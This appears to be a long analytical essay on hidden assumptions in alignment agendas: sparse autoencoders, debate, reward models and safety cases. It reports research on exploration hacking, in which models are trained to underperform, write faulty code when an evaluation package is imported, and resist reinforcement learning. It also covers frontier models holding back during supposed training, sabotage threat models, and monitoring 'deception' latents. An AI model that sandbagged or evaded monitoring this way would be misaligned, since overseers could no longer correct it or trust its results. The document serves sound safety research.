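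In one dictionary for the small model Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. Zhang and Wang added each latent's direction where neither was active. Each addition raised the model's score for the same next word, "aim", in at least 15 of 18 prompts. Someone explaining the model's output would therefore name different latents in different contexts, even though the two had similar effects. The dictionary would still score well on the usual measures, because few latents are active at once and neither of these goes unused.

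### Does a useful dictionary have to be unique?

Leask and colleagues suggest trying several dictionary sizes and keeping whichever suits the task, since no single size has to be the only correct one. In their tests, accuracy didn't rise consistently with size when they used single latents to detect known properties, such as the language of a text. Larger dictionaries also tended to do worse at removing one concept without disturbing others.

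Zhang and Wang report another version of this reply, from Peng and colleagues. Sparse autoencoders often do worse than methods trained on labelled examples at finding concepts researchers have already specified, but Peng and colleagues argue that they are good at discovering ones nobody had specified. Such a discovery can be valuable even if the dictionary is incomplete, redundant and different on every run.

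The reply is sound when the goal is to find things, but it doesn't help an overseer who searches the dictionary for signs of deception and finds none, because the same kind of search would have missed about 40 per cent of London's boroughs. Giving up the canonical list therefore removes the main reason to expect a large enough dictionary to reveal every danger. The dictionary can still produce leads, but each one needs a check that the latent's label describes something the network computes.

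## Do sparse autoencoder features match what the network computes?

The label on a latent describes the texts that make it fire. It doesn't cover whether or how the network later uses the latent's direction, which an overseer watching a latent labelled "deception" also needs to know.

### A correct label on an unused direction

Suppose a network has two activations. The first is high when a request is dangerous, and the second is high when it mentions a medicine. The next layer computes a refusal score by doubling the first activation and subtracting 1, and the network refuses if the score is above zero. When someone asks how much of a painkiller would kill a person, the activations are (0.9, 1.2), so the refusal score is 0.8 and the network refuses.

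A sparse autoencoder trained on these activations might find a latent with direction (0, 1) that fires whenever a text mentions a medicine. People label it "medicines", and the label is right every time. To test whether the network uses the latent, a researcher can delete it by subtracting its strength times its direction from the activations. The activations become (0.9, 0), and the refusal score is still 0.8.

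This latent would score well on all the usual measures. Deleting it raises the squared reconstruction error by 1.44, while keeping it adds only 0.12 to the sparsity penalty (with λ = 0.1). It is inactive on most texts, and its label predicts exactly when it fires. None of these measures depends on what the next layer does. Bricken and colleagues replaced the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, which involves later layers but tests all the latents at once.

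Deleting latents one at a time is a better test, though it can mislead too. Suppose the dictionary instead has a latent with direction (0.6, 0.8) that fires only above a strength of 0.6. It fires at 1.5 on the painkiller question and at 0.96 on a harmless question about medicines with activations (0, 1.2). It stays off for a dangerous request that doesn't mention medicine, with activations (0.9, 0), because the strength there is only 0.54. The label "medicines" still fits all three prompts. Deleting this latent from the painkiller question leaves (0, 0), and the network no longer refuses. A researcher might wrongly conclude that mentions of medicines cause refusals.

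### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

If good labels are evidence of what a network has learned, a network with random weights should produce bad ones. Bricken and colleagues checked this on one-layer models, and the label scores distinguished trained models from random ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

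They trained sparse autoencoders on each trained model and on three randomised versions of it. The first version had the weights from before training. The second replaced every trained weight with a random number, keeping the same average and spread. The third did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, so the same word had a different input each time it appeared.

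Automated descriptions of 100 latents per dictionary were scored by how well a language model could use them to judge whether marks on a passage showed where the latent fired. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models. Reconstruction quality was also much closer between trained and randomised models than between either and the control.

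Heap and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. Language is sparse, since any particular word is rare, and a random network may preserve that sparsity. Random layers may also make their inputs look sparser. Either way, a latent that fires on the word "dog" can get a perfectly accurate label in a network that has learned nothing about dogs.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomised models when they measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. In randomised models, the latents mostly fired on one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. The dictionaries of trained models therefore contained something that the others lacked and the standard scores missed. Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores can't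 establish that sparse autoencoders learn from trained models, not that the autoencoders fail to do so.

### Dictionaries with random parts

A second kind of check keeps the trained network and randomises the dictionary. Before running it, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations with known true features. They packed 3,200 features into 100 activations, with about 20 present at a time and some far more common than others. Each dictionary matched these numbers, with 3,200 latents and about 20 in use at once.

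All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents on each input, recovered 43 per cent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, but a similar design, BatchTopK, found 3 of 3,200 features while explaining about two-thirds of the variance. A sparse autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its input well and find almost none of the features, even when there is a definite set of features to find.

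Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so there Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary dictionaries with three handicapped ones:

- The frozen decoder fixes the latents' directions at random. Training can still adjust when each latent fires.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets the directions turn, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- The frozen encoder fixes at random the patterns that each latent responds to. Training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the directions.

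The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries of 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three runs. In the concept test, a classifier used a single latent to detect a concept such as the sentiment of a text. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The editing test replaced latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". It measured how often the model then placed Paris in Japan and how often its answers about other facts, such as the language spoken in Paris, stayed the same.

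| Dictionary | Variance explained | Concept test | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.2% | 72.1% | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 65.9% | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 69.2% | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 63.8% | 0.64 |

On automated labels, the ordinary dictionary scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88, while guessing would score 0.5. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30 per cent of the latents scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues suggest this is partly because, among tens of thousands of latents, a few will track almost any concept by chance.

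The paper's claim that its baselines "match" ordinary dictionaries is too strong. Its headline figures use whichever baseline did best on each measure. Across two designs and three model layers, the ordinary dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on the concept test and 20 of 30 on editing. The editing score also averages two parts, so an edit that changed nothing would get about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore poor, as is the 0.51 that the ordinary dictionary got at a later layer of the same model.

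The soft-frozen decoder, which did best, is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary true feature. But a direction can keep the required similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature, while two random directions in this model typically have about 0.02. Training could therefore have added a good deal of real information to the decoder. When the researchers raised the required similarity to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.3 with a feature, the concept test fell to 63.7 per cent and the editing score to 0.68.

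Even so, the differences on the label and concept tests are small, given how much the dictionaries differ in what they could learn from training. Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the three baselines alongside it.

### Training the same dictionary again

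If a network had one definite list of features and sparse autoencoder training found it, separate runs should return the same latents. But the runs Paulo and Belrose compared shared only about 30 per cent of their latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) asked how this overlap depends on the amount of training data. They trained dictionaries on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million.

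They paired each latent with its best counterpart in the reference, once by what makes it fire and once by its direction. A latent counted as recovered if both methods chose the same counterpart and both similarities were at least 0.7. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

| Training data | Recovered, BatchTopK | Recovered, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million tokens | 16.9% | 41.1% |
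| 50 million tokens | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was close to the reference dictionary's after 25 million tokens of training, and only modestly worse after 5 million. Label scores showed no steady trend, and dictionaries trained on less data sometimes scored higher than the reference. A researcher who looked only at these scores would stop training when most of the latents would still change with more data.

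The looser matches are hard to rely on. At 5 million tokens, both methods chose the same counterpart for two-thirds of the BatchTopK latents, but a latent and its counterpart could still respond to different things. In one ReLU pair with moderate similarity, the smaller run's latent responded to medical words, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with high similarity, both responded to comparatives such as "more than".

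More data clearly improves recovery, and the trend might continue. But recovery here means agreement with a larger run of the same method, which could itself be wrong. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that runs on more and more data converge to the same latents if, among other things, every dictionary that minimises the loss contains the same features. That premise is a version of Bricken and colleagues' 2023 hope for an idealised set of features. Because the theorem assumes the premise, it can't be evidence for it.

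Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Ghosh and colleagues, offer a more optimistic reading. They find that the latents that change from run to run contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that do recur. If this is right, the subspace a group of latents covers is fairly stable, even when the individual latents differ. But people label, monitor and delete individual latents, which are not stable across runs.

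### Simple probes and harmful requests

Researchers can also test a dictionary by using it for a task and comparing its results with those of a simpler tool. For detecting a known concept, the obvious comparison is a linear probe, which the tests on "quirky" models also used. Researchers fit one weight per activation so that the weighted sum is high for labelled examples of the concept and low for the rest. In the refusal example, a probe with weights of 1 and 0 and a threshold of 0.5 would identify every dangerous request. The tilted "medicines" latent would flag a harmless question about medicines and miss a dangerous request that didn't mention medicines.

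In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this kind in *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks*. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests to a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to stop a model from refusing. Some harmless requests contained harmful text but asked only for something innocent, such as a word count. The final test used requests from other sources, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that had not appeared in training.

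The linear probe generalized to unfamiliar requests better than classifiers built on the dictionary's latents. The researchers had expected the reverse, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents should have less chance to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples than one that uses every activation. The probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of request and 0.999 on new ones. The best single latent couldn't fit the training examples, and classifiers with about 20 latents did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on new ones. Retraining the dictionaries on chat data closed about half the gap.

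Smith and colleagues were unsure why. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the dictionary may have missed or distorted the concepts needed to detect it. They found that a probe trained on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations did worse on the new requests than a probe trained on the original activations, by 0.048 in AUROC for the standard dictionary. This comparison doesn't limit the number of latents used, so the gap indicates that the dictionary had lost relevant information.

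In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on 113 datasets, with tasks that ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They asked whether a practitioner who has five standard methods would do better with sparse autoencoder probes as an extra option. The practitioner picks the best method for each task on separate validation data, then reports its test score. The separate data matters because anyone who tries enough sparse autoencoders on the test data will find one that beats the baseline by luck.

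With plenty of data, the practitioner chose the new option on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the conditions harder, with as few as two training examples, very unequal classes, or up to half the labels flipped. The dictionaries didn't help on average in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test examples were of a different kind from the training examples, such as text in another language, the dictionary probes often did worse than ordinary ones. The results held in a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. The study isn't fully independent of DeepMind's, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

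In steering, researchers add a concept's direction to the model's activations to change what it writes, rather than reading the concept from them as in detection. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods, found that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". Smith and colleagues list it among the other negative results.

### What Google DeepMind changed

In an earlier progress update, the Google DeepMind interpretability team had listed its two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic research on them. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving this research lower priority. Smith and colleagues wrote that no single negative result had decided this. They had also seen failures on other tasks and known defects such as absorption, and they thought that if the method were a large advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where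 it beat simple alternatives.

The team still expected dictionaries to be useful for investigating puzzling model behavior, and suggested that researchers study the dictionaries' defects instead of trying to improve reconstruction. It moved toward comparing models before and after a change in training, and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described a further move away from reverse-engineering whole models and toward methods that researchers can test on safety-related tasks.

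### Finding what nobody has labelled

Peng and colleagues made the main defence of sparse autoencoders, which is that the method's strength is finding concepts nobody has specified. On this view, the comparisons with probes test sparse autoencoders on the wrong task.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in the discussion of the DeepMind results that sparse probing doesn't test whether a dictionary is crisp or complete. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalise better, because a concept defined by a dataset may not correspond to just a few of the network's own concepts. Another commenter argued that if the network's concept of harm differs slightly from the benchmark's, a latent that matched the network's concept exactly would do worse than a probe trained on the benchmark. The commenter proposed testing whether latents predict what the model will do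 next, such as whether it will refuse.

This objection is largely right, and it limits what we can conclude from the probing results about whether latents match what the network computes. It doesn't explain why information is missing from the reconstruction. The probing results also still count against the plan of monitoring a model by watching its "deception" latent, because the overseer wants to detect a concept that people have defined.

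There is evidence that dictionaries can help researchers find unexpected things. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probes too, and doubted that they would have noticed the problem without the dictionary. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets by reading the texts that most strongly triggered an ordinary probe. It is therefore unclear whether dictionaries are better for discovery than tools that take much less computing power to set up.

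Marks attributed only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value to finding unanticipated problems. He was more interested in cases where people know the problem but have no data that isolates it. His example was a model that might answer with what it believes (the direct translator) or with what people believe (the human simulator). If each mechanism had its own latents, people could use their labels to find and delete the wrong ones without any labelled cases.

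Marks and his colleagues had tried this on a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the latents that looked related to gender, using no examples that separated gender from profession. Later work found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks took this to mean the task was easier than he had thought, but that the argument still held in principle. The argument requires the dictionary to put the two mechanisms in different latents that people can tell apart, and tests in this area have failed to establish that dictionaries do this.

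### Better dictionaries

A second reply is that today's dictionaries are early versions. Smith and colleagues thought it extremely hard to tell fundamental defects from fixable ones, and saw Matryoshka autoencoders as a hopeful sign. These train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, so the small ones have to work on their own. They have made substantial progress on absorption and on latents that merge several concepts.

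But progress on one defect hasn't carried over to the others. In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, where some features were much rarer than others, Matryoshka was among the three designs that recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. TopK did best in that test, but on a real language model the handicapped versions of TopK still came close to the ordinary one. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which accompanied the study of 113 datasets, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness, and much of the work on new designs has aimed to lower it. Better training does improve dictionaries, as the results on chat data and on larger training sets show, but so far it hasn't closed the gap with probes or made individual latents reproducible.

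### Transcoders and circuit tracing

A third reply is to replace the sparse autoencoder with a transcoder. A transcoder takes a layer's input and is trained to reproduce the layer's output using a few latents at a time, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder reproduces its own input. In the refusal example, a transcoder for the next layer would not need a "medicines" latent, because medicines make no difference to that layer's output. With transcoders, researchers can trace which latents feed into which others to produce a particular answer, a technique called circuit tracing. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent can contribute to the outputs of several later layers.

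Training a transcoder addresses the weakness directly, because it rewards latents for reproducing a computation. It also adds a new assumption, that the transcoder computes its outputs the same way the network does. Training only requires the outputs to match on the training texts, so the transcoder could produce them differently. If every dangerous request in those texts happened to mention a medicine, a transcoder might respond to the medicine where the network responds to the danger. Researchers can check for this by changing the network's activations and seeing whether its output changes as the transcoder predicts.

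The random baselines haven't settled the question. Korznikov and colleagues say the same tests would work on transcoders, but they haven't run them and don't assume their results carry over. Smith and colleagues doubted that transcoders would transform the field soon. One participant in the discussion liked the work on cross-layer transcoders partly because the researchers accept that people may have to adjust the latents by hand, and so give up the idea of uncovering a "true basis".

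### Use in model audits

The last reply is that developers already use these tools to look for hidden problems in models before people rely on them. The comparisons so far give this reply limited support. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it. Marks, who worked on one, said that techniques based on sparse autoencoders had at first seemed the best available, until searching the training data by meaning proved a good alternative. An outside auditor may not have the training data needed for that search.

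Anthropic has also studied whether its Claude Sonnet model recognises when it is being tested, because a model that does might behave better in tests than in use. In his December talk, Nanda cited this work as a case where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

If an audit finds a real problem with the help of a dictionary, that is good evidence that the dictionary can produce useful leads. Showing that the audit succeeded because of the dictionary would require a second team to attempt the same audit without it.

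## What do these cases suggest about assumptions not yet found?

An audit team working without a dictionary would provide a baseline, which is one of several ways researchers have found hidden assumptions. The table compares the agendas, with years running from the work that made each promise to the work that made the missing condition hard to ignore. Debate has two rows because its fix also had a hidden assumption.

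| Agenda | Promise | Condition | How it was hidden | What exposed it | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward models | A learned score can stand in for human judgement | The score stays accurate on the outputs that training selects | Stated as a challenge, thought manageable | A synthetic gold reward | 4 (2018–2022) |
| Learning from human evaluators | People's choices teach a system what they want | Evaluators see everything that matters | Unstated in the case for the method | A robot hand on video, then a proof with worked examples | 0 to the first sighting, 7 to the theory (2017–2024) |
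| Debate | An honest debater beats a liar before a weaker judge | A debater who knows an argument is wrong can find the flaw | Covered by a stated assumption of unlimited computing power, left for later theory | People playing debates by hand | 2 (2018–2020) |
| Debate, repaired | An honest prover with a stable argument wins | Small errors in the sub-claims, even correlated ones, barely change the conclusion | Defined wrongly | Close checking of a proof | 1 (2025–2026) |
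| Eliciting latent knowledge | A reporter trained on easy questions answers hard ones honestly | Training favors the honest reporter over one that predicts human beliefs | Unstated in the simple proposal | A deliberate search for counterexamples | 0 (2021) |
| Sparse autoencoders | A large enough dictionary lists a network's features | A definite list exists, and a low training loss shows that the dictionary has found it | Stated as a conjecture, then built upon | Random baselines, simple probes and comparisons between dictionaries | 2 to 3 (2023–2026) |

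How long it took to find a hidden assumption depends on what counts as finding it. Leike and colleagues had already observed an agent gaming its reward model in 2018, but the effect wasn't measured until four years later. The delay was shortest for eliciting latent knowledge, where the research method included someone whose job was to break each proposal.

### What each means of exposure can find

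Researchers can play a method out by hand years before AI systems capable of using it exist. They find the strategies a clever person would think of, but are less likely to find those a machine learns in training, such as writing ever longer critiques because the judge favors length.

A search for counterexamples can be done on paper and can cover situations that no current experiment can produce, but it doesn't show how often they would arise. A synthetic gold standard lets researchers measure the size of a failure and plot how it changes, but it replaces people with another network.

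A random baseline catches scores that would look good whatever the method had learned. It is easy to add to almost any evaluation, but it doesn't show what went wrong. Checking a proof closely can uncover an error that no experiment would reveal, but this only works for agendas that have a proof.

Some parts of these agendas have been tested little or not at all. Gao and colleagues tested a single reward model, but not the chain of AI helpers that recursive reward modelling needs for tasks beyond human judgement. Korznikov and colleagues haven't run their random baselines on transcoders. ARC has no working anomaly detector to test against a baseline. According to Buhl and colleagues, most debate experiments up to 2025 used one set of reading questions and simple protocols that split claims only a few times. The theorems are about protocols that split them many times.

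### From five cases to the next one

The argument that more hidden assumptions remain can be set out in four steps:

1. Each programme lacked a condition that its argument needed, or had it wrong.
2. The condition appeared at the first demanding test.
3. Parts of every programme have not had a demanding test.
4. So those parts probably depend on further conditions that nobody has listed.

The first step is true of these cases. The second is less certain, because a test can easily be called demanding only if it found something. A fairer definition is a test that the method could have failed, with an independent way to tell whether it did. By that definition, sparse autoencoders passed an early demanding test in 2023, when the label scores for one-layer models distinguished trained networks from random ones. The failure came two years later, with larger models. Debate also passed its first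 small test, the game with handwritten digits. So the conditions appeared early, but not always at the first test.

The third step has good support. Besides the gaps above, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no known literature on how people could oversee large volumes of AI output, such as code and experiments from automated research.

The last step needs a reason to think that past searches missed something, and an example from proofreading shows how to look for one. Suppose two people read the same manuscript, and one finds ten errors and the other eight, with four in common. The second reader caught 40 per cent of the first reader's errors, and so probably about 40 per cent of all the errors, which would put the total at 20. Together they found 14, so about six remain. If they had only one error in common, the same reasoning would give a total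 of 80.

In debate, different searches have mostly found different problems. Experiments with human players ran into obfuscated arguments, a proof check found the faulty definition of stability, reinforcement learning revealed the judge's bias toward long critiques, and learning theory produced a scoring rule under which debaters may never improve. Only obfuscation was found twice, first as a theoretical worry and then in play. So little overlap suggests that more remains to be found. We can't use it to estimate how much, because the searches were looking for different kinds of problem and would have overlapped little anyway.

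### Selection, early warnings and ordinary progress

The table includes only agendas in which someone found a hidden assumption, so it can't show how often agendas fail in general. It would look the same if fifty agendas had faced demanding tests and only five had failed. This selection matters less for the claim about these particular agendas, which rests on what repeated searches within each one found. The inference is therefore strongest for debate, which researchers have searched in the most ways, and weak for agendas outside the table.

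Another objection, which is correct, is that researchers had flagged several of the conditions themselves. Leike and colleagues called reward gaming possibly the greatest weakness of their approach, Irving and colleagues listed unlimited computing power as a gap, and Bricken and colleagues presented their ideal set of features as a conjecture. In these cases, the researchers had already identified the condition, or something close to it, but had no estimate of how much depended on it. Testing the assumptions already listed would have helped more there than listing more of them.

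One could also see these cases as ordinary scientific progress, in which someone proposes an idea, others find the flaw, and the next version is better. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* accepts this description for most of science. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory forced them to give up the idea. The process works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. In alignment, the worry is that developers might rely on an optimistic safety assessment and deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error in the assessment.

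The five histories partly support the more relaxed view, because researchers found the hidden assumptions with small models, volunteers, and pen and paper, without a catastrophe. But these assumptions could all be exposed with systems that people can still check. An assumption that fails only when the AI is more capable than its overseers would not show up in the same way.

Automation could make hidden assumptions harder to find. The same paper predicts that AI research agents will make mistakes unlike human ones. For instance, an agent might reveal to a model that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py", which a human researcher is unlikely to do. Reviewers looking for typical human errors could miss mistakes like this.

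### Writing the list in advance

Researchers can try to write down a method's conditions before they surface. The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to do this for debate. A safety case gives reasons and evidence that a system won't do serious harm in a particular setting. Here the setting is an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman system for its own AI research, and the danger is that the system sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

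One copy of the system answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and sends out something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The argument that this is safe has four claims:

- Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
- With such play, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
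- Continued training during use stops the error rate from drifting above a limit ε.
- Errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

If the last claim holds, the setting is "low-stakes", meaning that a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Let ρ be the most that one decision can lose, k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and T the total number of decisions. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the total loss could be bounded by a constant times ρk√T + ρε′T. The first term covers the errors that retraining corrects, and the second covers those that debate never catches.

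If k = 10, the error rate is 1 per cent and we ignore the constant, 10,000 decisions give 1,000ρ from the first term and 100ρ from the second. At a million decisions both terms equal 10,000ρ, and beyond that the second term, for uncaught errors, is larger. Safety then depends on keeping ρ small, which is why the company confines the system and resets it. Buhl and colleagues also note that copies from different runs might coordinate, in which case their errors could accumulate despite the resets.

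The sketch lists five conditions: the models must not hold back during training, the protocol must defeat obfuscated arguments, human judgements must be good enough, arguments must be stable, and the setting must be low-stakes. Buhl and colleagues attach possible defeaters to the claims, which are statements that, if true, would undermine the evidence. One is that a debater could give the same word different meanings in different sub-claims. Cross-examination prevents this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

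The safety case for debate leaves some evidence boxes in its diagram empty, including one for stability and one for the claim that holding back is the main way training could settle on the wrong behavior, which it describes as "mostly a hunch". It also includes a claim that no further problem with the human-judged process that debate imitates has been missed, to be supported by enough attempts to break that process. The diagram therefore allows for undiscovered assumptions, but the evidence that none remain would be a record of people having looked for them.

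Buhl and colleagues' list has held up fairly well since May 2025. At the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute reported that debate can backfire when debaters exploit a judge's systematic biases, a case where the list's condition on human judgements fails. Buhl and colleagues had also warned in a footnote that the judge might miss claims that are true but subtly misleading, a problem Holland and colleagues later analysed.

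The list didn't protect them from the faulty definition. They described stability correctly in words but made a mistake in the formal version, on which the promised proof depended. They had also said that instability would make the protocol less useful but not unsafe, and the corrected theorem is consistent with this. But the list left out their treatment of human judgement as a black box, which Li and colleagues proved limits every such protocol.

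*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for departing from the practice of safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to reduce hazards, whereas alignment researchers have mostly presented theirs as justifications after development. This matters because a list of conditions written once, at deployment, can't include those found later. Buhl and colleagues do plan to continue training during use, but that corrects the model without updating the argument.

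### When a model avoids what training would reinforce

The condition that models must not hold back concerns exploration hacking. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the model tries. In a training run of 80,000 attempts, a behavior the model tries once in 1,000 attempts will appear about 80 times. If the model avoids that behavior and tries it only once in ten million attempts, the run will probably contain no examples to reward.

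In debate, a model might avoid a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. The reward would level off, just as it does when the debaters have found the best strategies, so the training curve wouldn't show the difference. Both debaters usually come from the same model, so they might avoid the same arguments. Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards, but they didn't know how to get them. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater, train the other further and see whether the frozen debater's reward falls. If the other debater also held back, though, the reward wouldn't fall, and the test would miss the problem.

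In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can resist training in this way. They count a model as exploration hacking if, on some training prompts, it almost never tries the behavior the developers want even though it could. Its behavior on a similar prompt, or after a small change to its weights, shows that it could. They deliberately trained versions of Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, to do this, then used reinforcement learning to try to bring back the hidden ability.

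One version wrote faulty code when the task imported Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software package for safety evaluations. It passed about 65 per cent of the tests without the import and about 20 per cent with it. Reinforcement learning failed to raise the pass rate with the import, although the model kept its full ability on other tasks. It did raise the rate for a version that had received 40 steps of the original training instead of 180.

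A model's strategy for resisting training mattered more than how reliably the model followed it. On multiple-choice biology questions, a model that had learned to give any wrong answer went from 25 per cent correct to over 50 per cent under reinforcement learning. One that had learned to pick the shortest answer didn't improve, even though it followed its rule less consistently (80 per cent of the time, against 95). The training method compares several attempts at the same question, so if every attempt picks the same answer, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing. Models found it harder to resist training on tasks with graded rewards, such as programs scored on many tests. A debate verdict that only names a winner may be closer to the multiple-choice case.

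Jang and colleagues could detect their underperforming models fairly easily. Another AI system identified them by reading their work, and small random changes to their weights partly restored the hidden ability. Ten steps of training on examples of correct behavior raised accuracy on the biology questions from 80 to 98 per cent. But these models reasoned openly about underperforming, and overseers won't have correct examples for tasks beyond their own ability. Jang and colleagues suggest using examples from weaker, trusted models or from easier tasks, but they haven't tested this.

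They also tested whether current models would engage in exploration hacking without special training. Twelve frontier models answered virology questions after reading files that described a supposed training run. A judge model found exploration hacking in 23.3 per cent of trials when the files explained everything, including why and how to hold back, and in 17.9 per cent when they gave the least information. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models don't do this spontaneously, and that many reason about training without acting on it. The 17.9 per cent rate fits poorly with that conclusion, although even those models had read that they were in training. No training took place, so the audit measures the models' willingness to hold back, not whether doing so would have worked.

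Evidence from one model family and one training algorithm now shows that a model can resist reinforcement learning if trained to. It doesn't show that models will learn to do so by themselves.

### The case for methods without guarantees

One could draw the opposite lesson from these histories. If arguments made in advance keep missing conditions, researchers might do better to work on failures they can measure now, keeping what helps and replacing what breaks. Nanda's move toward interpretability methods that researchers can test on safety tasks fits this approach. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) applies it to training, using AI systems to look for ways to reduce ten known alignment failures.

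A related approach, AI control, assumes the model may be untrustworthy and tries to limit what it can do. Developers already apply control techniques to running AI agents, but *Comprehension Audits* notes that nobody has yet demonstrated a safety case showing that such controls are sufficient.

The histories give this view some support. In four of the table's six rows, experiments or practical trials exposed the condition, and reward models became useful products without a guarantee. Measuring a method's performance also makes its failures visible, while a theorem can lead people to trust a method more than the theorem's conditions justify.

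But measurement depends on conditions too. The paper on automated researchers acknowledges that its benchmarks only stand in for misbehavior in real use, that it checked for lost ability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following, and that it didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further reinforcement learning. A programme that works this way assumes that important failures will appear in something people can measure, and in time to be corrected, which *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* disputes.

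Explaining in advance why a method should work also gives critics a specific claim to challenge. Barnes and Christiano could recognise obfuscated arguments as a threat to the whole method because the 2018 paper had explained why honesty should win. A method supported only by good test results has no such argument behind it, so it is harder to say which observation would count against it.

In 2026 Irving, the mathematician Daniel Murfet and colleagues founded Sequent, a nonprofit later renamed Resolution, to look for reasons for confidence before superhuman systems exist. They wrote in their founding post that most methods at AI companies "do not yield principled insight into if or when they will fail". They plan to prove guarantees under assumptions about training, then bring practice as close to those assumptions as they can, even if the assumptions don't strictly hold. They don't expect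 to prove guarantees for neural networks. They also say that a method like debate is useless if practical training can't reach its safe equilibrium.

They respond to unknown conditions by pursuing many lines of research at once, all of which could fail. If five approaches each independently had a 20 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 67 per cent. If all five depended on the same unlisted condition and so succeeded or failed together, that chance would still be 20 per cent.
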